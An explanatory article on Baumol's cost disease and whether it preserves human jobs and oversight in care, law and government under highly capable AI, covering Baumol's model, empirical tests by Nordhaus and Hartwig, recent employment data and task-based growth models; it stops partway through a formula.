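# Baumol's cost disease and human roles under highly capable AI

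## Baumol's cost disease and the case for lasting human roles

Baumol's cost disease, also known as the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of activities whose productivity, or output per hour of work, grows slowly. A factory worker produces far more in an hour today than a century ago, while a nurse bathing a patient or a cellist playing Beethoven gets through about as much as before. But nurses and cellists could take other jobs, so hospitals and orchestras have to raise pay roughly in step with other employers. Because output per hour has barely changed, the higher pay makes their services more expensive. The American economist William J. Baumol developed the idea with William G. Bowen in a study of the performing arts, and gave it a general form in a 1967 paper about the finances of large cities.

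For most of its history, Baumol's cost disease was seen as bad news, an explanation of why schools, hospitals and city governments cost more each year without obviously doing more. Some economists now see it as a reason for hope. If AI makes some activities far more productive and leaves others much as they were, spending and workers should shift toward the others, and people should keep lasting roles in places like hospitals, courts and government offices. Other economists think AI breaks this mechanism because it can raise productivity in the slow activities too. The answer matters for more than wages, since people in these jobs also make decisions about other people, and their presence may be one of the checks on what AI systems do.

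### Baumol's two-sector model

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides economic activities into two types. In the progressive sector, innovation, capital investment and economies of scale steadily raise output per hour. In the stagnant sector, which Baumol called "nonprogressive", productivity rises only occasionally. Baumol argued that an activity's place depends mainly on its technological structure and only secondarily on accidents of its history, so the division is more than a ranking of industries by past productivity growth.

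The structural difference is whether labour is a means of making the product or is "itself the end product". Someone who buys an air conditioner does not know or care how many hours of work went into it. If the maker uses 10 per cent less labour and price and quality stay the same, the buyer will not notice, so manufacturers have been able to cut labour year after year. Teaching is an example of the second kind, since parents judge a school partly by how many children share a teacher. Baumol thought they would grow uneasy at elementary classes of 50. His extreme case was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of human work to perform, and audiences would not be pleased if the players cut that to two.

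He warned against taking the division too strictly. It is "a matter of degree", with many activities in between, and productivity can rise a little even in the extreme cases. The jet aeroplane, for example, raised the productivity of a professor flying from New York to California to give a lecture. Broadcasting also created close substitutes for live performance that reach far more listeners per hour played. An activity can therefore stay stagnant in its original form while a progressive substitute develops.

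Three further assumptions make the model easy to solve. First, Baumol ignored every cost except labour, which he admitted was unrealistic. Second, he let money wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, which matters here only for the general price level. Third, he assumed that wages in the two sectors rise and fall together, and he called this assumption far more important and more realistic than ignoring other costs. Because workers can move over the long run, pay in one line of work may lag behind pay in another for a while, but the gap cannot widen indefinitely unless the lagging activity is disappearing. For simplicity, he set the two wages equal.

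In symbols, let L1 be the number of workers in the stagnant sector and L2 the number in the progressive one, with a and b fixed numbers for how much a worker in each produces at the start. Output in each sector after t years is then

Y1 = a·L1
Y2 = b·L2·e^(rt)

where r is the yearly growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector. A worker in either sector earns W·e^(rt), a wage that also grows at rate r. Four propositions follow.

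### The four propositions

**Relative cost rises without limit.** The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker. In the progressive sector both grow at rate r, so the unit cost stays at W/b. In the stagnant sector only the wage grows, so the unit cost is W·e^(rt)/a. The relative cost of the stagnant product is therefore (b/a)·e^(rt), whatever wages do, so long as they are the same in both sectors. In Baumol's illustration, pay and progressive productivity both rise by 2 per cent a year, so factory costs stay constant while the cost of a concert rises by 2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the relative cost of the stagnant product grows to about four and a half times its starting level in fifty years.

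Nobody in the model becomes poorer as a result. An hour's wage still buys exactly as much of the quintet's playing as before, and far more air conditioners. The quintet has become more expensive only relative to other goods.

**Output shrinks in relative terms if buyers are sensitive to price.** Suppose people always split their spending between the two products in the same proportions, whatever the prices. Since labour is the only cost and wages are equal, the split of workers stays fixed too. The stagnant sector then produces the same amount each year while the other sector's output multiplies, so the stagnant sector's relative output falls toward zero. If buyers are more sensitive than that, workers also leave the stagnant sector and its output falls in absolute terms. Baumol's examples were hand-made pottery, made-to-measure clothes, and the great country houses that even the wealthy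 no longer wanted to run. He expected some such activities to shrink to luxury trades, others to depend on donors, and amateurs to take over many of them.

**Labour moves to the stagnant sector if the ratio of outputs holds.** The ratio might hold because the government subsidises the dearer product, because buyers hardly respond to its price, or because they want more of it as they grow richer. Baumol thought higher education fitted the last two descriptions, since families kept paying rising fees for degrees that good jobs required. Write K for the number of stagnant workers per progressive worker at the start. To keep outputs in proportion, the stagnant sector has to match the other's productivity growth with extra people, so L1/L2 must grow as K·e^(rt). The stagnant sector's share of all workers is then

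L1/L = K·e^(rt) / (1 + K·e^(rt))

and this share approaches 100 per cent as time passes.

If the sectors' outputs stay in fixed proportion, total output grows at the rate r/(1 + K·e^(rt)). This is r multiplied by the share of workers in the progressive sector, where productivity is rising, so growth slows as that share shrinks.

An example with K = 0.25, one stagnant worker for every four progressive ones, shows how much depends on r.

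| Years | Stagnant share of workers, r = 3% | Growth of output, r = 3% | Stagnant share of workers, r = 20% | Growth of output, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.4% | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | 25% | 2.2% | 65% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 31% | 2.1% | 93% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 53% | 1.4% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The 3 per cent columns resemble the shift that rich countries went through over two generations. The 20 per cent columns roughly show what AI might do to the progressive sector if the rest of the model stayed as Baumol wrote it. The change that takes half a century at 3 per cent takes less than ten years at 20 per cent. After twenty years at the faster rate, nearly everyone works in the stagnant sector, and growth has fallen to the rate that the 3 per cent economy reaches after fifty years.

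Both cases rest on the extreme assumption that outputs stay exactly in proportion. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace one product with another when relative prices change. It is zero when the output ratio is fixed and one when the division of spending is fixed. Between zero and one, workers still move toward the stagnant sector, but more slowly than at zero. With an elasticity of one half and r at 3 per cent, that sector's share of workers rises from 20 to about 35 per cent in fifty years. Above one, workers move out of the stagnant sector.

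Economists broadly accept the mechanism but disagree about where it applies. After Baumol died in 2017, the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of American economists whether rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services such as education and health care more expensive. According to Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, 59 per cent agreed, or 88 per cent when the pollsters weighted answers by each respondent's confidence. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had tested the idea on decades of American industry data, disagreed because he thought the effect could go either way depending on the demand for labour. David Cutler of Harvard was uncertain, saying that the claim holds for sectors without technological change but that health care has a great deal of it. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford thought economists greatly overstate how much of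 the rise in education costs the effect explains.

### From a budget problem to a case for human work

Baumol used the model to explain the rising budgets of cities. The model also implies that jobs move to the stagnant sector. For this reason, the economist Alex Imas calls cost disease under AI "a feature, not a bug" in *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay on work after advanced AI, and credits the point to Saffron Huang. Human services become relatively expensive as everything else becomes cheaper, and the money spent on them is income for the people who provide them.

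The case rests on rising incomes as well as relative costs. As automated goods get cheaper, people's real incomes rise, which changes what they want. Imas expects them to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services in which the person who provides them is part of the value. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, hospitality staff and clergy, as well as artists and craftsmen. If these services also resist automation, cost disease amplifies the shift. On this account, a nurse's job would survive even if a machine could do each of the nurse's tasks, provided patients still preferred the nurse and could pay.

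*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a preference for human company. Its main example is corn, which machines have made so cheap to grow that a pound of kernels sells for about 10 cents at the farm gate, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around 4 dollars. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and retailing, which still include many tasks that people do slowly. Such tasks are bottlenecks that limit total output, because success elsewhere cannot make up for a shortage of them. Computing shows the same pattern. A smartphone can multiply pairs of four-digit numbers about 500 billion times a minute, yet American business investment in computer equipment and software still peaks at around 4 per cent of national output, because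 what computers do well has become nearly free.

The commentary concludes from this, counterintuitively, that where AI outperforms workers, they should hope it does so by a wide margin. A machine only slightly cheaper than a person takes the job without lowering prices much, and its owner collects most of what the worker used to earn. A vastly cheaper one leaves buyers with money to spend on whatever people still do. The argument assumes that progress is uneven and leaves some tasks for people. Under full automation, where AI excels at every cognitive and physical task and people are content to have robots serve them, the machines' owners would take nearly all the income. AI Frontiers treats the outcome in that case as a matter for politics.

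Here, "highly capable AI" means systems between those two situations, able to do nearly all cognitive work, with physical work possibly lagging behind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why this would differ from earlier automation in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might gradually lose influence over society. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to judge when and how to use it. AI systems can increasingly do both, so displaced workers can no longer rely on moving into more complex work, as they used to.

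The definition applies unevenly to the sectors people usually name as refuges for human workers. Much of care is physical, and a robot that inserts intravenous lines, changes bedsheets and moves patients is a different achievement from a program that reads scans. Legal work and most office work in government consist of reading, writing, judging and talking. Under the definition, AI could do nearly all of this work, so any lasting human role in it would have to exist for some reason other than AI being unable to do it.

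### Why care, law and government

Cost disease applies to restaurants and string quartets as well as to care (health, education and looking after people), law and government. Care, law and government deserve separate discussion because people in these sectors make decisions that others cannot easily escape, such as who gets treatment first, who receives a benefit and who goes to prison. An AI system that decided badly in a café would lose customers, but one that decided badly in a welfare office would harm people with nowhere else to go, and someone would have to notice and correct its mistakes.

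The EU AI Act covers much the same areas in *Annex III*, its list of the uses of AI that the European Union treats as high-risk. They include systems that judge whether someone is eligible for public benefits or health services, sort emergency calls and patients by urgency, mark students' work, allot school places, help police assess evidence or the risk of reoffending, and help judges research the law and apply it to a case. The law requires human oversight of such systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of that requirement, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and halt the system. The Parliament and the Council postponed these rules in 2026, and they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

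Kulveit and colleagues give a broader reason to care who staffs these institutions. Governments depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers and police can disobey orders, and officials use some discretion when they apply rules. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its security forces. In their view, this everyday dependence on human cooperation does more than elections to keep states roughly in line with what citizens want, and it has been hard to appreciate because no state has ever done without it. If they are right, how many people work in government, and in which positions, matters for safety as well as employment.

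### Four quantities that come apart

Arguments about "the human role" in a sector tend to slide between several different measurements.

*Spending share* is the fraction of all spending that goes to the sector. The cost disease predicts this one most directly.

*Human cost share* is the fraction of the sector's costs that goes to people rather than to machines, buildings, energy and the computing power that runs AI. A proper count includes people paid throughout the supply chain. A laboratory that buys an automatic analyser pays fewer technicians, but part of the analyser's price goes to the people who designed and built it. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, made this point in a 2026 interview he and Imas gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that, counted this way, capital's share of American computers and electronics has stayed at around half, with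 the rest going to labour. He expects the real break with the past to come when some products need no human work at any stage.

*Headcount*, the number of people who work in the sector, depends on the sector's payroll and rates of pay, since the same money can employ a few surgeons or many care assistants.

*The power to decide* is the ability to settle a case, and to change what a machine has proposed.

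In Baumol's model the first three are the same. Labour is the only cost, so the human cost share is 100 per cent, and wages are equal, so the stagnant sector's share of spending equals its share of workers. The 53 per cent in the table is both shares. They are no longer equal once machines make up a substantial part of a sector's costs. Suppose care takes 20 per cent of all spending and pays 60 per cent of that to people, so care workers receive 12 per cent of all spending. If care doubles to 40 per cent of spending while its human cost share falls to 15 per cent, care workers receive 6 per cent, half their earlier share, even though the sector has grown as cost disease predicts.

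Imas's claim is about where spending and employment go. He grants that the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, may fall at the same time, and argues only that the relational sector will keep it well above zero.

The link to decision-making power is even looser, since no economic quantity measures that power. A single judge may decide matters that affect millions, while a large workforce of care assistants may decide very little. In the interview with Patel, Imas describes a doctor whose tasks have all been automated except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients will pay more for a doctor to do this, the job belongs to the relational sector and may well last. But the machine makes the diagnosis, and the doctor could keep the salary and the patient's trust without necessarily being able to catch a mistake.

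The phrase "human in the loop" hides this difference. Imas uses it for a person whose involvement is part of what the customer buys, and in that sense a barista is in the loop. In writing on AI safety, it means an arrangement in which a person must take part in a decision or approve it before it takes effect. Human oversight is broader, and means a person's real ability to notice, question and reverse what an AI system does. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats approval of every action as one extreme form of oversight. Other forms include auditing a system periodically, or monitoring it and stepping in when something looks wrong, and these may need far fewer people.

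### The argument in five premises

No single author makes the whole argument from cost disease to lasting human control. Baumol describes the mechanism, Imas and AI Frontiers apply it to AI, and writers on AI governance connect human staff to human control. The combined argument needs five premises.

1. Care, law and government are stagnant: output per hour of human work in them grows slowly, and will go on growing slowly when AI is highly capable.
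2. Demand for them holds up as they grow dearer.
3. Machines cannot replace the people in them.
4. The wage link holds, so that pay in these sectors keeps pace with pay elsewhere.
5. The people employed there exercise real oversight of the AI systems around them.

The premise of stagnation extends Baumol's strong claim about technological structure into the future. Past slow productivity growth supports this premise only if the nature of the work caused the slowness. If the limits of the machines then available caused it, the past growth rate is weak evidence about what better machines will do.

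Sustained demand distinguishes Baumol's third proposition, illustrated by higher education, from his second, illustrated by hand-made pottery. This demand can come from private buyers, insurers or taxpayers, and in care, law and government much of it comes from taxpayers. The premise that demand will last is therefore partly a political forecast.

Baumol never had to assert that machines cannot replace the people, because his model contains no machines apart from whatever raises r in the other sector. For AI, that claim needs separate support, and there are at least three possible kinds. Machines may lack the skill, particularly manual skill. Customers may want a person, as Imas expects. Or the law may require one, as it does with judges. These supports vary in strength from place to place, and a sector could lose one and keep another.

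In Baumol's account, a hospital raises nurses' pay because other employers, whose workers are becoming more productive, would otherwise hire the nurses away. With highly capable AI, this holds only if other employers keep competing for the same workers. If they stop, the stagnant sector might still employ many people, but nothing in the model would raise their pay.

The oversight premise concerns what people do in their jobs, while the other four concern whether the jobs exist and what they pay. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to asserting it in general form. They predict that a growing percentage of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to running and monitoring machines. They expect market forces to drive the change because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their forecast covers the whole economy without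 singling out care, law or government, and it depends on their view that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI.

Human jobs and human oversight can also be lost separately. A court system might cut nine-tenths of its staff and still have a judge read the file and decide every case. A health service might double its staff while software decides who receives treatment and no employee can change its decisions.

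## What the record of structural change shows

Three of the five premises concern trends economists have tracked for decades: how fast productivity grows in the stagnant sector, whether demand for its output holds up, and whether its pay keeps pace. Baumol argued in 1967 mostly from examples. The fullest test came four decades later in Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which used accounts from 1948 to 2001 for 67 American industries that together covered the whole economy.

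### Nordhaus's test on American industries

Nordhaus calculated how fast productivity, prices, output, hours and wages grew in each industry, then estimated how much the other four growth rates differed when productivity grew one percentage point a year faster. A coefficient of −1 for prices would mean that they grew a full point more slowly. To keep booms and recessions from distorting the results, he averaged growth over either the whole period or four spans of 11 to 16 years. He ran each test on all 67 industries, on 14 broad groups, and on the 28 industries whose output statisticians can measure fairly well.

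Nordhaus's clearest result was for prices. Among the well-measured industries, the coefficient of price growth on productivity growth was −0.965, which is statistically indistinguishable from −1. He concluded that at least 95 per cent of the gains from productivity growth went to buyers as lower prices. When an industry's productivity growth lagged the others' by one percentage point a year, its prices rose about one point a year faster, as Baumol's first proposition predicts.

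Buyers reacted to those prices, and in the well-measured industries each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.76 points of growth in real output, the quantity produced. Output therefore grew more slowly in stagnant industries, which contradicts the fixed ratio of outputs assumed in Baumol's third proposition. Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff had reported in 1985 that the ratio stayed roughly constant in the post-war United States, so that rising relative prices pushed up the stagnant services' shares of spending and jobs. Nordhaus found that the ratio was no longer constant when output was measured with chained indexes, which update the weights on different goods every year.

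Spending on an industry is price times quantity, so the effects on price and quantity nearly cancel. The coefficient for nominal output (output at current prices) was between −0.21 and −0.28, and it came close to significance only at the lenient 10 per cent level. It implies that when a product's relative price rose by 10 per cent, people bought about 7 per cent less of it. Sellers' revenue rose slightly, but much less than it would have if buyers had ignored the price.

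Hours worked matter most for a claim about lasting jobs, and their coefficient in the well-measured industries was a modest −0.26. In the earlier example, with a 3-point gap in productivity growth and a fixed ratio of outputs, the stagnant sector's share of workers rose from 20 to 53 per cent in fifty years. With Nordhaus's coefficient, it rises to about 27 per cent, and the progressive sector's output roughly triples relative to the stagnant sector's. So the stagnant industries' share of employment grew slowly while their share of real output shrank.

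Individual industries mostly fit this pattern. Social services, business services, broadcasting, air transport and health services grew fastest in nominal output, and all but air transport had low measured productivity growth. Leather, railways, farming, coal and textiles grew slowest in nominal output, although their productivity rose quickly. Within manufacturing, however, the employment result reversed, and factories with faster productivity growth gained hours of work relative to others. Nordhaus thought foreign trade probably explained this. A manufacturer competing with imports can win many new customers by cutting its price, whereas a local hospital cannot. If AI lets distant firms sell diagnoses or legal advice, buyers of those services may switch providers just as readily, and providers with slower productivity growth would lose work as they became more expensive.

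Nordhaus's tests supported the wage link. An extra 1 per cent of productivity went with only 0.017 per cent more in wages. Over the half-century, that would put pay in the industry with the best productivity record only about 8 per cent ahead of pay in the worst. Baumol and Bowen had argued in 1965 that stagnant productivity kept performers poor, but Baumol told Nordhaus in 2004 that he no longer thought stagnant sectors necessarily paid badly. The spread in wage growth between industries was 132 per cent, so workers could still fall behind for reasons other than stagnation in their own industry. The wage link protects nurses' pay from slow productivity growth in nursing, but not from most other causes of low wage growth.

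Baumol had also predicted that overall growth would slow as stagnant activities took up more of the economy. Nordhaus tested this by averaging productivity growth across industries, weighted by their shares of spending in different years. Weights from later years, when stagnant industries had larger shares, gave a lower average. He estimated that the shift had cut productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year over the half-century, which still left growth far above Baumol's limit of zero.

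### The trouble with measuring services

Care, law and government are mostly missing from the best of this evidence. Hartwig (2010) points out in *‘Baumol’s Diseases’*, a study of Switzerland, that most of Nordhaus's 28 well-measured industries are in manufacturing. Economists usually count government and many services among the sectors whose output they can hardly measure, because there is no agreed unit. A hospital's output could be counted as patients treated or health restored, and a court's as cases closed or disputes settled fairly.

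Bad measurement can also create the appearance of cost disease. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose the index for medical care misses improvements in treatment and so overstates price growth by 2 percentage points a year. Measured output and productivity will then grow 2 points too slowly. Across industries, such errors produce a negative link between productivity and prices even if none exists. Nordhaus named this as his main statistical worry. An index that misstates the price level by the same percentage every year doesn't cause this problem, because the error doesn't affect growth rates.

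Nordhaus (2002), a study of American productivity, excluded sectors whose output statisticians measure by inputs. If they count a government office's output as whatever it spends on staff and equipment, its measured productivity cannot grow, however much faster the office works. For some public services, the stagnation that Baumol's argument assumes is therefore partly a result of how statisticians measure output.

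In their 2019 study *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok examined what the money spent on American schools and health care bought. They considered the popular explanations for rising costs, including administrative bloat, and concluded that most of the increase came from hiring skilled workers in greater numbers and at higher wages. American schools now have far more teachers per pupil than in 1950. This supports the premise that demand for education and health care holds up as they become more expensive, since buyers and taxpayers paid the higher wages and still wanted more staff. It does not settle whether productivity stagnated, because better teaching and medicine would not appear in a count of staff.

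### Tests in other countries

Hartwig repeated Nordhaus's tests on other countries and found a weaker price effect. The table shows the change in yearly growth associated with one extra point of productivity growth. The Japanese figures come from Hartwig (2019), *Further insights into 'Baumol's disease' in Japan*.

| Country and period | Prices | Real output | Nominal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1948–2001 | −0.97 | 0.67 to 0.76 | −0.21 to −0.28 |
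| Japan, 1973–2005 | −0.63 to −0.66 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Switzerland, 1991–2007 | −0.16 to −0.20 | 0.65 to 0.67 | about 0.5 |

The last column matters for the case for human work because a positive number means that spending moved toward the progressive industries, as it clearly did in Switzerland. Fast-improving Swiss industries gained in quantity while their relative prices fell only slightly. The Swiss test is weaker than Nordhaus's because it covers at most 17 years and has no data on capital. Hartwig calls the Japanese evidence on nominal output inconclusive.

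The hopeful view of AI depends on productivity gains reaching buyers as lower prices. When firms with rising productivity keep the gains, as Swiss firms seem to have done, buyers have less left to spend on nurses and teachers.

Evidence from Japan also casts some doubt on the claim that wages rise together across industries. Most of the wage coefficients were small and statistically insignificant, but two were above 0.3, and Hartwig had found the same mix in the European Union. Pay in some Japanese and European industries may therefore follow the industry's own productivity, in which case pay in stagnant industries would fall behind. Hours shifted less strongly toward stagnant industries in Japan than in the United States or the European Union, with average coefficients of −0.08 to −0.15.

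### Whether the disease has a cure

Other economists questioned the division into progressive and stagnant activities itself. In 2003, Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth announced in the title of a paper that "Baumol's Disease" had been cured. They had found that after 1995 labour productivity in American service industries grew about as fast as in the rest of the economy. Much of the improvement came from industries such as retailing, wholesaling and finance, which had used computers effectively. Health care and education improved less, so the cure was partial. But the episode shows that an industry can stagnate for decades and then start to improve when a suitable machine becomes available.

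Baumol, Blackman and Wolff had described the opposite path, in which automation can make an activity cheaper for years and still leave people as its main expense. They called an activity "asymptotically stagnant" if it combines a part that improves quickly with a part that hardly improves, and computing was one of their examples. Suppose a computing job costs 90 dollars in machine time and 10 in programming, and that machine time gets 20 per cent cheaper each year while programmers' pay rises by 2 per cent. After ten years the job costs about 22 dollars, and more than half of that is programming. After twenty it costs about 16, nearly all of it programming, and from then on the cost rises with programmers' pay.

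Nicholas Oulton showed in 2001 that the growth slowdown need not follow if stagnant services are inputs to other firms. In an economy whose only final product is cars, for example, car makers might raise their own productivity by 2 per cent a year and spend 30 per cent of the value of their cars on accounting and design services, whose productivity grows by 0.5 per cent. Cheaper services make cars cheaper too, so overall productivity grows by 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 per cent. If the services' share rises to 50 per cent, overall productivity growth rises to 2.25 per cent, even though more of the work is now in the slower industry. Hiroaki Sasaki replied in 2007 that growth still falls in the long run as long as consumers buy some services directly, such as nursing and schooling.

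Oulton's result also requires the services' productivity to grow at least a little. Hartwig and Hagen Krämer examined six large rich countries and found that business services had grown in importance while their measured productivity had fallen, so in practice they added to the drag on growth. Oulton suspected that the figures contained measurement errors.

Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides (2007) added capital to Baumol's model. In their version, the economy can keep growing at a steady rate while workers move between sectors, provided consumers do not readily swap one sector's product for another's. In the long run, workers end up in either the consumer sector with the slowest productivity growth or the sector that makes the machines. The model still predicts that jobs move into stagnant work, but the economy as a whole does not stagnate.

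Georg Duernecker, Berthold Herrendorf and Ákos Valentinyi cast doubt on that prediction. They divided American services into those with fast and slow productivity growth, and found that buyers substitute between the two groups, though they hardly substitute between services and goods. In their model, the slowest services therefore do not take over the economy, which limits the future drag on growth. This matters for AI because an online course competes with a classroom more closely than a washing machine does, so a person whose main rival is another service has weaker protection than the comparison with factory goods suggests.

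### Trades that shrank as they grew dear

Readers took Baumol's 1967 paper as a forecast that stagnant activities would absorb the economy. He replied a year later that he had meant only to suggest several possibilities, and that no single path would fit activities as different as schooling and building stately homes.

Among the well-measured industries in Nordhaus's accounts, five produced less in 2001 than in 1948: tobacco, local passenger transport, private households, leather and miscellaneous repairs. Measured productivity fell in tobacco, transport and repairs, which makes them clear examples of stagnant industries. Nordhaus blamed regulation for the decline of tobacco. Repairs most likely declined because of cost disease itself, as a repairer's hour became more expensive while factories made replacements cheaper.

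"Private households" in such accounts means the paid work of maids, cooks, gardeners and other domestic staff. Domestic service employed well over a million women in Britain around 1900, but by the 1960s live-in servants had almost vanished from middle-class homes. The work was as labour-intensive as any in Baumol's examples, and its wages rose with those in other sectors, which helped to destroy the trade. Shops, offices and factories offered women better pay and more freedom, so a maid cost more each decade. Families who had once thought servants essential stopped hiring them and did the work themselves with vacuum cleaners and washing machines.

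Nobody built a machine that could do all of a maid's work. Households combined cheap machines with their own unpaid time and accepted a somewhat different result. A trade can therefore lose most of its workers even if no machine matches them at the whole job, so assuming that machines cannot replace a sector's workers does not rule out this kind of loss.

Schools and hospitals did not decline as domestic service did, largely for two reasons unrelated to productivity: someone other than the user pays much of the bill, and parents and patients find it hard to do without them.

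### Jobs in occupations exposed to AI since 2023

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so about four years of employment figures now cover an economy in which machines do cognitive work. The American totals show no collapse. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

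The low unemployment rate, however, makes the labour market look stronger than it is. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by a million people over the year, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Hourly pay had risen by 3 per cent and prices by 3.7 per cent, so real wages fell. The hopeful version of cost disease relies on rising real incomes, which American employees have not seen so far. A single year of inflation is little evidence about AI, though.

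Larger changes appear among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow workers in occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as software engineering and customer service. They found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, while the employment of experienced workers held steady. In the August 2026 revision, which uses data to June 2026, young workers' employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, while the number leaving changed little. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers.

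The three economists find no sign of displacement across the whole economy. They present the figures as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

Other studies are similarly divided. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but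 had not been searching added almost two points to the unemployment rate, but the study still found no significant rise that summer.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Census figures cover the most exposed degrees, while Fairlie and Wu averaged over all recent graduates. A graduate who cannot find programming work and takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. The French evidence is similarly mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms that used AI heavily had no fewer employees overall than other firms.

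Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted how many people they employed and left base pay largely unchanged. Stable pay fits the wage link, but the link depends on progressive employers bidding for workers. A graduate who becomes a teaching assistant because software firms have stopped hiring puts no pressure on the school to raise pay.

Official forecasters expect the older pattern to continue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects 3.5 per cent more American jobs in 2035 than in 2025, with private health care and social assistance supplying about 37 per cent of the increase. The Bureau attributes the growth in these care jobs to an ageing population and more chronic illness. Taxpayers may still choose to fund fewer staff in a sector with stagnant productivity, and the Bureau expects federal government employment to fall by 3.4 per cent.

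### A record from before machines could do cognitive work

The older evidence is most reliable on how people respond to prices. Buyers moved away from things that became more expensive, at a fairly predictable average rate, and competition usually passed productivity gains on to them. There is no strong reason to expect AI to change this behaviour, but the historical estimates may not hold for much larger productivity gaps. If productivity growth differed by 20 percentage points a year between sectors, the stagnant sector's share of workers would rise from 20 to about 41 per cent in twenty years under Nordhaus's hours coefficient, compared with 93 per cent in Baumol's extreme case. But Nordhaus estimated that coefficient from much smaller gaps, over decades in which people had time to retrain and retire.

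The evidence is much weaker on which activities will be stagnant. In the 1980s, writing software was a standard example of work that was hard to automate, and the computing example above depends on it. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems on a widely used programming test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. Productivity in programming had grown slowly for forty years because of the limits of the machines of the time. The same could be true of diagnosis, legal drafting or the processing of benefit claims, and regressions on data from 1948 to 2001 cannot rule that out.

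Nordhaus found that changes in labour's share of an industry's income had a very small and statistically insignificant effect on the hours worked there. Differences in productivity growth explained the movement of jobs between industries. With highly capable AI, labour's share could change faster than anything else, in hospitals and government offices as well as in factories. A stagnant sector could then keep its share of national spending while most of the money went to the owners of machines. That barely happened in the half-century Nordhaus studied, so the historical record is a poor guide to it.

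## Growth models in which human work stays the bottleneck

Baumol's model permanently assigns each activity to one of two sectors, which fits AI poorly because AI keeps spreading to new kinds of work. Growth economists therefore study AI with the task model, in which firms produce output by completing many tasks and give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Firms automate one task at a time, as a machine becomes cheaper than a worker for that task.

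Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in a 2019 paper. They found that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth, however fast the other tasks improve. The model also allows for explosive growth if machines take over every task, in both research and the production of goods. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built much of his recent work on the paper, including the 2025 lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

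### Cost disease inside the task model

The model combines tasks into total output as follows:

Y = (α1·y1^((σ−1)/σ) + α2·y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, y1, y2 and so on are the amounts of each task that firms complete, the α's are weights for how much each task matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task that firms complete in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks largely determine output.

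Suppose a clinic's treatments need laboratory tests and consultations, each with a weight of one, and σ is 0.5. The formula simplifies to 1/(1/tests + 1/consultations). With 10 units of each, the clinic produces 5 units of treatment. If a machine raises the number of tests to 1,000, output rises to 9.9, and even an unlimited supply of tests would raise it only to 10, because consultations have become the bottleneck task, or weak link.

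The clinic's spending shifts in the same direction. If prices reflect what each task contributes, tests fall from half of all spending at the start to 1 per cent once there are 1,000 of them. Consultations take the other 99 per cent, although doctors work no faster. This is cost disease among tasks instead of industries. Growth also slows, as Baumol predicted, because further improvements in testing soon add almost nothing.

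### What free tasks would be worth

The same formula gives the gain from making some tasks free. Suppose those tasks took a share s of all spending beforehand. Write F for the output of the tasks that become free and R for the output of the rest:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = αF·F^((σ−1)/σ) + αR·R^((σ−1)/σ)

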